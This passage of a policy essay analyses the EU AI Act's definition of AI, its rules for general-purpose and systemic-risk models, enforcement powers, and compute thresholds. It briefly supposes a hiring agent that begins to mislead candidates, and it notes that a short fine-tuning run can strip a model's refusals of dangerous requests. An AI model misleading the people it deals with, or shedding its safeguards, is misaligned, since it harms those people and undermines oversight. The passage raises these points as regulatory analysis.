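The optimisation paragraph also mentions linear and logistic regression, and readers disagreed about what this meant. Both methods fit a formula to past cases, which a lender can use to score an applicant from income, debts and payment history. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, reported that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression. The next day, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, argued in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the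 exclusion covers regression only when someone uses it to improve optimisation. If an agency uses it to decide who gets public benefits, the system is adjusting a decision-making model, which the Commission's own reasoning leaves inside the definition.

The group also found that the Commission contradicts the Act. According to a recital, a system's capacity to infer takes it beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling". The Commission wrote that the excluded optimisation models can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. The objection seems sound, and the recital carries more weight because it is part of the law.

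ICCL also criticized the Commission's suggestion that many years of established use could indicate that a system does only basic data processing, calling it "bizarre". The Commission also excluded simple predictors because of their performance, though it conceded that they may technically use machine learning.

Length of use is a poor test for a law that is meant to last. It comes close to turning McCarthy's complaint into a legal rule, because a method could stop counting as AI once it became familiar, even though a rejected loan applicant would suffer the same harm as before. The Commission treats long use only as an indication, and only for the optimisation group, so there is little reason to predict that language models will one day drop out of the Act this way.

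The legal status of expert systems is no clearer. The European Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, but later refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. The distinction may be whether the software combines its rules to reach new conclusions or carries out a fixed sequence of steps, but a hospital with an old diagnostic program would still have to work out for itself which kind it has.

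### Schuett's case against defining AI at all

Schuett doubted that better drafting could solve such problems, and proposed six criteria for a legal definition:

1. It does not include cases that need no regulation.
2. It does not leave out cases that do.
3. It is precise enough to show clearly whether a case is covered.
4. People without expert knowledge can understand it, at least in principle.
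5. Applying it takes little effort and only information that people typically have.
6. It can accommodate technical progress.

Schuett based the first four criteria on general legal principles, such as proportionality and legal certainty, and the last two on good legislative practice. Existing definitions of AI failed the first three. Some even left out dangerous systems because those systems worked badly. A definition based on achieving goals, for example, would miss a self-driving car that could not reliably recognise pedestrians. Schuett considered it debatable whether existing definitions met the fourth and fifth criteria. They clearly met only the sixth, partly because some had already lasted for decades. Those definitions may have lasted because vague wording contains little that new technology can contradict.

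Courts routinely interpret imprecise words, but Schuett argued that "AI" is unusually vague and that leaving the problem to judges only changes who has to solve it.

Schuett instead proposed starting from the risk a law is meant to reduce, then defining the law's scope by the technique, application or capability that causes it. Only definitions by application avoided covering too much, and none of the three avoided covering too little. Definitions by capability were the most flexible, while definitions by technique might not last, because nobody could know how long today's techniques would stay in use. Schuett therefore recommended combining the three, as in a law on "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning".

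In that example, the law would no longer apply if a police supplier trained an equally invasive system by another method. A rule that requires several elements at once is more precise, but it stops working as soon as any one of them goes out of date. A rule based on the application alone would probably last longer, but it would also cover some harmless systems.

In a later version of the paper, which covered the Commission's 2021 proposal, Schuett called the proposal's definition of AI an "empty shell" because the real scope came from combining the techniques in Annex I with a separate list of high-risk uses. Schuett approved of this structure but wanted more distinctions within it, because a recruiting system built on simple statistics poses less risk than one built on supervised learning. The Irish group's argument implies the opposite, because it focuses on the decision being made about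 a person. Schuett's distinction makes sense if the danger is that nobody can explain the result, but much less sense if the danger is unfair refusal, which a simple formula can produce just as well.

### Whether a broad definition does any harm

Defenders of a wide definition can reply that most of these disputes, such as whether a spam filter counts as AI, don't matter because the definition alone imposes almost no duties. Under the AI Act, a system generally faces duties only if it falls under a prohibition, a high-risk category or one of a few transparency rules. The European Commission expects that the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no requirements.

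The reply is a good answer to the complaint that the Act's definition covers too much. The definition still creates some work, because the Commission offers no complete list of what is in or out and expects an individual assessment of each system. But a company whose software is nowhere near a prohibited, high-risk or transparency category usually doesn't need to settle whether that software meets the definition.

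An AI law does not cover a system that its definition leaves out. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan among the high-risk uses. The high-risk duties can apply to a lender's regression formula only if the formula counts as an AI system, however many people it wrongly turns away. Because a wrongly excluded system escapes every later part of the law, exclusions deserve more scrutiny than inclusions.

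The reply also depends on the rest of the statute. Officials who borrow a definition for another law may not copy the filtering provisions that made it harmless. The American definition had this problem when it was moved from defence budgets into regulation.

### Four systems under four definitions

The table applies four of the definitions to an expert system that draws conclusions from rules written by doctors, a linear regression fitted to a bank's past loans, a large language model, and a team of agents from three companies that divides a job among its members. The entries are interpretations of the wording, not court rulings. The entries for the final Act also draw on the Commission's guidelines.

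| System | Commission proposal, 2021 | Council text, 2022 | Final AI Act | US defence act for 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based expert system | Caught: Annex I names expert systems | Unclear: one recital includes expert systems, another excludes purely human-written rules | Unclear: the guidelines mention both AI and "non-AI" expert systems | Unclear: it may "approximate a cognitive task" |
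| Linear regression for credit scoring | Caught: a statistical approach | Caught, probably: a recital treats the similar logistic regression as machine learning | Unclear: readers dispute the exclusion | Unclear: it learns from data, but so does much ordinary statistics |
| Large language model | Caught: machine learning that generates content | Caught: the text names generative AI | Caught: it infers how to generate content | Caught: a neural network that learns from data |
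| Team of agents from three companies | Each agent caught; the team unclear | Each agent caught; the team unclear | Each agent caught; the team unclear | Each agent caught; the team unclear |

None of the four definitions clearly excludes any of these systems. They cover the language model most clearly, although three of them predate ChatGPT. Most of the doubt is about whether they cover methods that are decades old.

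The team of agents raises a different problem because every definition refers to "a system", and none specifies whether separately supplied agents that cooperate for an afternoon form one system or several. If one company sold the whole team as a single product, the question would be easier to answer, and a definition based on systems would work better than the invented rule on model size, which missed a product made of twenty small models. If three companies supplied the agents, the definition could miss the team in the same way.

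### Definitions that became too narrow and definitions that decide little

Few of these definitions became too narrow, and those that did mostly relied on an assumption about how AI works. The OECD's phrase "human-defined objectives" implied that people write down a system's goals, and the OECD removed it after language models made that doubtful. A law limited to supervised learning would have had the same weakness. The OECD made the change fairly quickly and entirely in public, perhaps because its text was voluntary and gave nobody a legal exemption to defend.

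The American definition survived for the opposite reason. It covers so many systems that no likely advance in AI would fall outside it. That was good enough for its original purpose of counting AI projects, since officials can tolerate including some that are not really AI. If the definition were used to trigger a safety duty, it would do almost nothing to separate dangerous systems from the rest.

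Article 3(1) falls between the two. It is broad enough to cover new kinds of model but still excludes some simpler software, so a lender or a hospital may learn that its software is exempt. A quiet failure is most likely at this boundary, because rejected applicants would not know that the definition had left them without the Act's protection.

Every version of the EU's definition of AI covers ChatGPT, including the first, proposed in 2021. For the most capable models, the 2021 proposal's main weakness was that it attached most of its duties to listed uses, and a model that people can use for almost anything had no obvious place on the list.

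## How the EU AI Act was rewritten for general-purpose models

The EU dealt with that weakness while it was still negotiating the Act. The Commission drafts EU laws, then the Council and Parliament each adopt a position and negotiate the final text. Between 2021 and 2023, each institution proposed different rules for models without a fixed purpose, and three large governments tried to replace those rules with codes of conduct.

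### The gap in the 2021 draft

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted the risks of "specific uses of AI" into four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Most duties fell on the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that put it on the market for one of the listed uses. The provider had to manage risks, keep logs, control the quality of its data and make human oversight possible.

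Sorting job applications is one of the high-risk uses. A company that trains a small model on its own hiring records and sells it as a CV sorter can meet these duties because it knows where the data came from, can test whether the model marks down older applicants, and can retrain the model if it does.

A start-up might instead build its CV sorter on another company's chatbot model. It writes some instructions, adds a page where recruiters upload CVs and pays the model's developer for each query. Under the 2021 draft, the start-up was the provider and had all the duties, although it had never seen the training data and could not change the model. The developer could do both, but it had no duties for the hiring tool because it had never offered the model for hiring. If a thousand start-ups used the same model, each would have had to examine it from the outside, and any bias in it would have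 appeared in all their products.

The draft also made no provision for dangerous uses that companies don't advertise. Nobody markets a chatbot as an aid to making weapons, so a list of intended uses would never include weapon-making. The Commission could have added uses to the high-risk list later, but only within areas the list already named, such as employment or policing.

### The Council's provisions of December 2022

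Governments had noticed the problem before ChatGPT existed. France chaired the Council in the first half of 2022. On 17 May, member states discussed a French text that defined general-purpose AI systems and set requirements for them, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The text's examples of what such systems do included image and speech recognition.

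The position that ministers adopted on 6 December 2022 put these rules in a new part of the Act, Title IA. The provider of a general-purpose system that might be used as a high-risk system, or as a component of one, had to meet the high-risk requirements and give information to companies that built on the system. But the high-risk requirements would apply only after the Commission had adapted them to general-purpose systems in implementing acts (detailed rules adopted under an existing law), so the Council had not yet agreed on what developers would have to do to meet them.

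A provider was exempt from these obligations if its instructions explicitly excluded all high-risk uses. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to expect misuse. Still, the developer in the hiring example could have excluded all high-risk uses, including recruitment, and left the start-up in roughly the same position as under the 2021 draft.

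In its *Comment on the Council's General Approach* (2022), Bitkom, which represents more than 2,000 German digital companies, opposed any rules for general-purpose AI in the Act, arguing that they undermined its "risk-based approach", under which duties depend on how AI is used. It also objected that the Council was leaving the central question to the Commission. Bitkom wanted each duty to go to whichever company could best control the risk, if necessary through contracts. That principle is sensible, but a ten-person start-up has little power to negotiate with a large AI developer.

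### ChatGPT and Parliament's foundation models

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the ministers' vote and too late to affect their text. Parliament had not yet adopted a position, so its members could respond, and they added a new category, the "foundation model". Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* quotes the definition as a model "trained on broad data at scale" that is "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks. Parliament approved its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (GALA, 2023).

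The foundation-model article in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) set requirements that developers had to meet before releasing a model, whatever its intended use. They had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They also had to check their data sources, test the model, write documentation for companies building on it and register it in an EU database. Developers of generative models had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

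Parliament's change was bigger than the Council's because it regulated the model itself, whereas the Council had started from high-risk uses and worked back to the model. Judging by the duties it chose, Parliament feared that developers would keep the knowledge and control while their customers carried the legal burden. But its article had no size threshold, so a small European developer would have had the same duties as OpenAI.

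### The November paper and the December deal

That was close to what France, Germany and Italy feared. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two young companies trying to catch up with American developers. In a joint paper in November 2023, the three governments called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, which briefly describe what a model can do and where it fails, and would face no sanctions at first. This fitted the governments' argument that regulation should be technology-neutral.

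Negotiators settled on two tiers of rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, in the first 22 hours of talks that lasted more than 37. All general-purpose models would have to meet transparency requirements. Models that might pose systemic risk would face stricter requirements, and negotiators set the threshold for this tier at 10^25 FLOP of training compute.

Observers disagreed about who had won. Agence Europe reported that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed", with the codes surviving only as a supplement to the law. Gibson Dunn's *The EU Agrees on a Path Forward for the AI Act* (2023) called the tiers, which the Commission had first proposed, a compromise between Parliament and the three governments. Both accounts are partly right, because Parliament secured binding rules and the three governments got much of what they wanted on how many companies would face duties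 beyond documentation and copyright. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk.

| Text | What it regulated | What a general-purpose developer owed |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Listed uses | Nothing specific to such models |
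| Council, December 2022 | General-purpose systems with a possible high-risk use | High-risk requirements, once adapted, unless it excluded those uses |
| Parliament, June 2023 | All foundation models | Risk reduction, data checks, testing, documentation and registration |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Applications, with codes of conduct for models | Model cards, with no sanctions at first |
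| Final Act, 2024 | General-purpose models in two tiers | Documentation and copyright duties for most; risk duties for the most capable |

### What counts as a general-purpose model

The final Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". This definition sets no numerical threshold, and a developer could dispute what "significant" means. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before the duties took effect, therefore added a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

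The threshold of 10^23 floating-point operations is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. An earlier working paper had suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that its example models below 10^23 were unrepresentative, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

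The rule of thumb has exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a smaller model is general-purpose if it turns out to be widely capable. This seems a good way to use a number that will go out of date, because the Commission can replace it without amending the Act, and the legal definition stays the same. This leaves some legal uncertainty, since these guidelines, like those on the definition of AI, are not binding.

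Every provider of a general-purpose model has four basic duties. It must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two, unless the model carries systemic risk.

The Act addresses the problem in the hiring example mainly through the duty to inform other companies. The European Commission's *ANNEX XII* lists the information the start-up can expect to receive, including the tasks the model is meant for, the formats it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data. The start-up can use this information in its risk assessment, but it still cannot change the model. The Act has therefore improved the start-up's access to information more than its control over the model.

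The duties for general-purpose models, which were added to the text last, have applied since August 2025. The high-risk duties for hiring tools, which were central to the original draft, will not apply until 2 December 2027 because the EU postponed them in 2026 (Council of the EU, *Timeline*). The start-up therefore already has a right to the information it will need to meet its high-risk duties.

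### The systemic-risk tier

A model enters the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. That threshold was still in the law as of 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

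The presumption is a fixed number, but the legal test behind it depends on what counts as "most advanced", and the Commission expects that bar to rise as models improve. This keeps the definition current without amendment. But many of the dangers do not shrink when a better model comes out. A developer that trains a model in 2028 as capable as the best model of 2026 could argue that the model is well behind the frontier, even if it would be just as useful to someone making a biological weapon.

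The Commission's 2024 answers suggest the defence that society may adapt to increasingly advanced models. This is plausible for hacking, where defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. It is less convincing for biology, where a new vaccine takes much longer than a software update.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before the main run starts. Notification can therefore come before the model exists, much earlier than the "before release" trigger in the invented rule on model size.

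The provider can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It must supply evidence, such as benchmark results or forecasts, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on safeguards, such as the model's refusal of dangerous requests, because the tier is meant to ensure that such safeguards exist and work. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify it again when the relevant facts change substantially.

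Article 55 of the AI Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), gives providers of models in this tier four further duties. They must evaluate the models, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models against theft and attack.

### Designation under Annex XIII

Designation is for models below the compute threshold that are as powerful or influential as those above it. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria the Commission must consider. They include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and the model's autonomy, tools and reach. The Annex presumes a high impact on the market once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

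This list is probably the most adaptable part of the chapter. An efficient model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would not trigger the presumption, but the Commission could still designate it based on its test results or popularity. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but it must wait at least six months and give new reasons.

Designation depends on someone noticing the model. The Commission can act on its own initiative or on an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The Commission has been able to designate models since August 2025, but its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the panel had only "recently" held its first meeting. The experts responsible for alerts were therefore not yet meeting for most of the first year.

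### Models that change after training

Much recent progress comes from refining models after pre-training, which makes it harder to say when one model ends and another begins. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the large pre-training run starts as part of that model's life, so retraining it after release does not create a new model. The developer must update the documentation and keep assessing risks throughout. This suits the way companies now work, but a model may end up behaving very differently from the one first documented, so a lot depends on how seriously the developer treats updates.

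Under a separate rule in the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, that is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

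The hiring start-up could fine-tune its chatbot on 50,000 past applications and stay far below both thresholds. This is partly intentional, because the Commission did not want every small business that adjusts a model to take on a developer's duties. It concedes that few modifications currently meet the criterion and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking".

The weakness of the compute threshold is that compute measures the work that went into a modification rather than its effect. A short training run can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. This may greatly change the systemic risk, so the underlying test could cover whoever did it, but the threshold suggests that they are not covered. The Commission's reasoning implies that the original developer should foresee modifications below the threshold in its own risk assessment. That is realistic when the developer hosts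 the model and can monitor its customers, but much harder once anyone can download the weights.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies that detail in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts drafted it with contributions from companies, researchers and campaign groups. *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help industry comply with the Act.

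The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it still owes the legal duties and must show another way of meeting them. The Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their measures with the Code's and warns that they may receive more requests for information. For signatories, the Commission focuses on checking whether they follow the Code, and it may take their compliance into account when setting a fine. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so xAI gets these advantages for that chapter alone.

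France, Germany and Italy thus got their codes, but with a binding law behind them. Much of the safety chapter is what Coglianese and Lazer called management-based regulation. Commitment 8, for example, sets requirements that don't depend on how a model works. A company must assign four responsibilities for risk (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power.

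It is not obvious what the commitment requires in practice. In October 2026 the European Commission published a report devoted to interpreting it, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which includes a detailed checklist. Inspectors can use the checklist, but a company could complete it and still ignore its risk officer.

Martino Lena (2026) makes a more basic criticism in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, enforces definitions that the companies partly wrote. Developers decide what "safe" means, which test result is conclusive and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. This would let outsiders compare companies, but the AI Office would still have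 to judge which choices were good enough, which is the harder part of its job.

### Reasoning models and agents

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Six weeks later OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Reasoning models are a fair test of the Act because they were a new type of model that arrived just after legislators had finished the text.

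The Act's rules for counting training compute handled reasoning models fairly well. Developers train these models with a great deal of reinforcement learning, and the Commission's guidelines count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer privately generates 100 sample answers and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. But the total excludes the compute a finished model uses to produce answers. A model below 10^25 FLOP that becomes much more capable when it uses more compute per answer would therefore enter the upper tier only if the Commission designated it. Reasoning models did not require an amendment to the Act, but they made it depend more on the Commission's judgement and less on the automatic trigger.

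The European Commission states in its published answers on the Act that agents are not a separate legal category and that the existing definitions are "sufficient" to cover them, though it describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary". An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The model's autonomy and access to tools can be decisive for designation.

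That answer settles whether the Act covers agents, but its duties may still not suit them. Developers assess a model before they know which browser, mailbox or bank account a customer will connect to it. Under the Code, developers are supposed to consider such uses, which helps with the ones they can foresee.

Supervision is also divided. The AI Office supervises an agent if the same company made both the agent and its underlying model. Otherwise, a national authority is generally responsible for the agent and the AI Office for the model. If the hiring start-up let its tool write to candidates and book interviews, and the tool began to mislead them, each authority could reasonably suspect that the fault lay in the part the other supervises. Crootof and Ard warned about gaps of this kind.

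The Commission has been looking for better measures. In October 2025 its research arm published six studies on subjects such as compute thresholds, safety benchmarks and a model's reach, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025).

### The powers that began in August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before any authority could punish a breach. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself and require a company to reduce a risk, and the Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Commission can fine a provider just for refusing a request for information (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

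The Commission's strongest power is to restrict a model or remove it from the market. In September a spokesman said it could even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By December the Commission was considering formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents with their agents.

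Providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until August 2027, which is almost five years after ChatGPT's release.

These powers matter because much of the system relies on companies' own reports. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups and their supporters point out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and ask that the EU be able to verify claims about compute and test results. The case for verifying compute seems especially strong, because a developer that underestimated its training compute would not appear in the upper tier, and without an independent estimate the AI Office would have little reason to ask why.

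### Whether timing or design saved the Act

The first draft of the EU AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared while the text could still be changed, and legislators added a chapter on these models, so the Act may have been lucky in its timing. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly commentary, also links the change to the rapid spread of generative AI.

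Work on rules for general-purpose models began before ChatGPT. The French text came in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, and the Council had also finished its provisions by then. GPT-3 was almost a year old when the Commission published its draft, which had no provisions for models like it. ChatGPT was built on an improved version of GPT-3, and the biggest change in late 2022 was probably in how many people had tried such a model. Its release made members of Parliament want to be seen to act on what had been a technical question in a Council working party.

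The final text of the Act could absorb the jump to general-purpose models, but the 2021 draft could not. Under the draft, the Commission could have added new hiring or policing uses to a list, but could not have imposed a duty on the developer of a model with no listed use. Designation, the moving standard for the most advanced models and the replaceable guidelines, which helped the Act cope with reasoning models, all came later. Lawmakers could adapt the Act mainly because the legislative procedure was still open, and its present flexibility is largely a result of those changes.

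If the 2021 draft had become law before ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI would have had to tell users that they were talking to a machine. Companies that built high-risk products on the underlying model would have had nearly all the other duties. Other laws would still have applied, such as the privacy law that Italy's data protection authority used in 2023 to make OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there for about a month. But privacy law would not have required anyone to test whether a model could help with a biological attack.

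The Council's version would have done somewhat better, because the Commission could have written duties for general-purpose developers after ChatGPT's release without waiting for a new law. But those duties would have come from the high-risk rules, and a developer could have tried to avoid them by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions.

Parliament and the Council could have amended the Act, and doing so need not have taken three years. They passed the 2026 amendments about seven months after the Commission proposed them. But those amendments mostly postponed or eased duties, and new duties for model developers would have met much more resistance. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half of the EU's population. Four governments representing more than 35 percent of it can block a law in the Council, so the three would have needed only one ally.

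In December 2023, France, Germany and Italy had a strong reason to compromise on the rules for models. Blocking those rules would have put the whole Act at risk, after more than two years of work and six months before a European election. If the Act had already been law, the three governments could have refused the rules and lost nothing, and codes of conduct without sanctions would have been a likely outcome.

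The Commission can change the compute threshold, the designation criteria and its guidelines without a new law, but it cannot create a new kind of duty, such as one for groups of agents from several companies. Adding such a duty is harder now than when the Act was being negotiated, because a government that dislikes it no longer has to risk the rest of the Act to stop it.

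## Compute thresholds and other measures that decide which models are covered

Since 2023, lawmakers have used several training compute thresholds, including the EU's 10^25 FLOP, to identify the most capable AI models. Training compute appealed to them because developers can estimate it before training starts, and because models trained with more compute were usually more capable. The second reason is now much weaker. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it released that year, including some at the frontier, fell below the threshold in California's SB 53.

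### Estimating training compute

A dense model uses every parameter to process every token, which is a word or part of a word. Its training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Each parameter takes part in two operations when the model reads a token, one multiplication and one addition. The training algorithm then works backwards through the network to calculate how to change each parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

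The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the EU's threshold and less than half of California's.

In a mixture-of-experts model, only part of the network handles each token, so an estimate of training compute should count only the active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, would take 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. An outsider who knew only the total size would calculate 9 × 10^25, which is twenty times too high. Reinforcement learning adds compute that the formula leaves out, because the model has to generate many answers before it learns from any of them.

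A model's compute total also depends on the number format used. Chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or less precise 8-bit ones, and the usual count treats both operations alike. Vladimir Nesov, commenting under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, says Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Two developers could therefore run the same chips for the same time and get totals that differ more than fourfold.

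### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold | Consequence of crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government on training and safety tests |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Presumption that the model is in the systemic-risk tier |
| California, SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports, with more duties for large companies |
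| New York, RAISE Act, 2025 | 10^26 | Safety framework and incident reports |

Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says SB 53 inspired the New York and Illinois frameworks.

When the White House chose a threshold of 10^26 operations for its 2023 executive order, no publicly known model had reached it. The threshold remained in use after the order ended because states adopted it. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from autumn 2024, quotes California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asking whether a threshold should depend on cost and computations at all, or whether officials should evaluate a system's actual risks. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses 10^26 to define the models it covers.

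### How a fixed number falls behind

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same result with less compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated this gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that took 10^26 FLOP needs about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. After three years it needs

10^26 ÷ 6^3 = 10^26 ÷ 216 ≈ 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP

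By then, matching the capabilities of a model that only just crossed California's threshold when it was new would take less than a twentieth of the compute set by the EU's threshold.

The calculation makes three assumptions, none of them certain: that the rate stays constant, that every developer can use the improvements (many of which are trade secrets), and that the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls as fast as the compute needed for a given benchmark result. An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. At that slower rate, the three-year figure is 4.4 × 10^24, nearly ten times as high. That is still far below the original threshold, so both estimates imply that the threshold would eventually miss models as capable as those it was set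 to cover, though the slower rate would delay this.

The commentator BackslashN worries that cheap training undermines international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Nesov, another commentator, replies that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. If Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods save a factor of three, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching its successors would take more. Both figures are Nesov's guesses, but it is true that training models with the newest abilities can remain expensive even as last year's abilities get cheaper to reproduce.

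Reinforcement learning causes a different problem. SB 53 and the European Commission both count it towards the total, but a FLOP used for it may add much more or much less capability than a FLOP used for pre-training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincides with reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes from OpenAI's own data that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from what it did after pre-training.

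Size had already stopped rising in step with quality. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that earlier GPT releases were each about 100 times larger than the last, and that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern, which it did not. In a note quoted by Willison (2025), business professor Ethan Mollick wrote that Anthropic had said in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, though future models would be much bigger.

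No threshold in the table counts the compute a finished model uses to answer questions. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token it writes, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP. If the same model reasons for a million tokens first, it uses at least a thousand times as much. It may then solve problems it previously could not, while its official training compute stays the same.

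Distillation can bring training compute furthest below the thresholds. Training a student model of 30 billion parameters on two trillion tokens written by a stronger model takes 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a two-hundredth of SB 53's threshold. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 tried to deal with this by also covering models distilled from a covered model, if the compute cost more than $5 million. At the Commission's 2024 figure of tens of millions of euros for 10^25 FLOP, training this student would probably have cost less than $5 million.

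### Harmless models above the threshold

A fixed threshold can also come to cover too many models. As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, a training run that only a few companies could afford in 2023 becomes an ordinary expense. In 2024, the Commission knew of only a handful of companies developing models in its upper tier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26, with more models added each year than the year before.

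The forecast may be too high, since it predates Anthropic's disclosure by about 20 months and developers who need less compute will exceed the threshold less often. But its direction seems right for companies that train inefficiently. In 2028 a retailer might use 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a mediocre general-purpose assistant that no expert considers dangerous. Under the AI Act, the retailer would have to notify the Commission and argue for an exemption. A much stronger model from a more efficient developer could fall below the threshold, so the same threshold can be too low for one company and too high for another.

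Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. In their median forecast, it covers a steadier 14 to 16 models a year. The retailer would no longer be covered once the largest run had grown enough. But the rule would also stop covering other models that were still as dangerous as before, and officials would need to know the size of the largest run, a figure companies rarely publish.

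### The December 2026 disclosure

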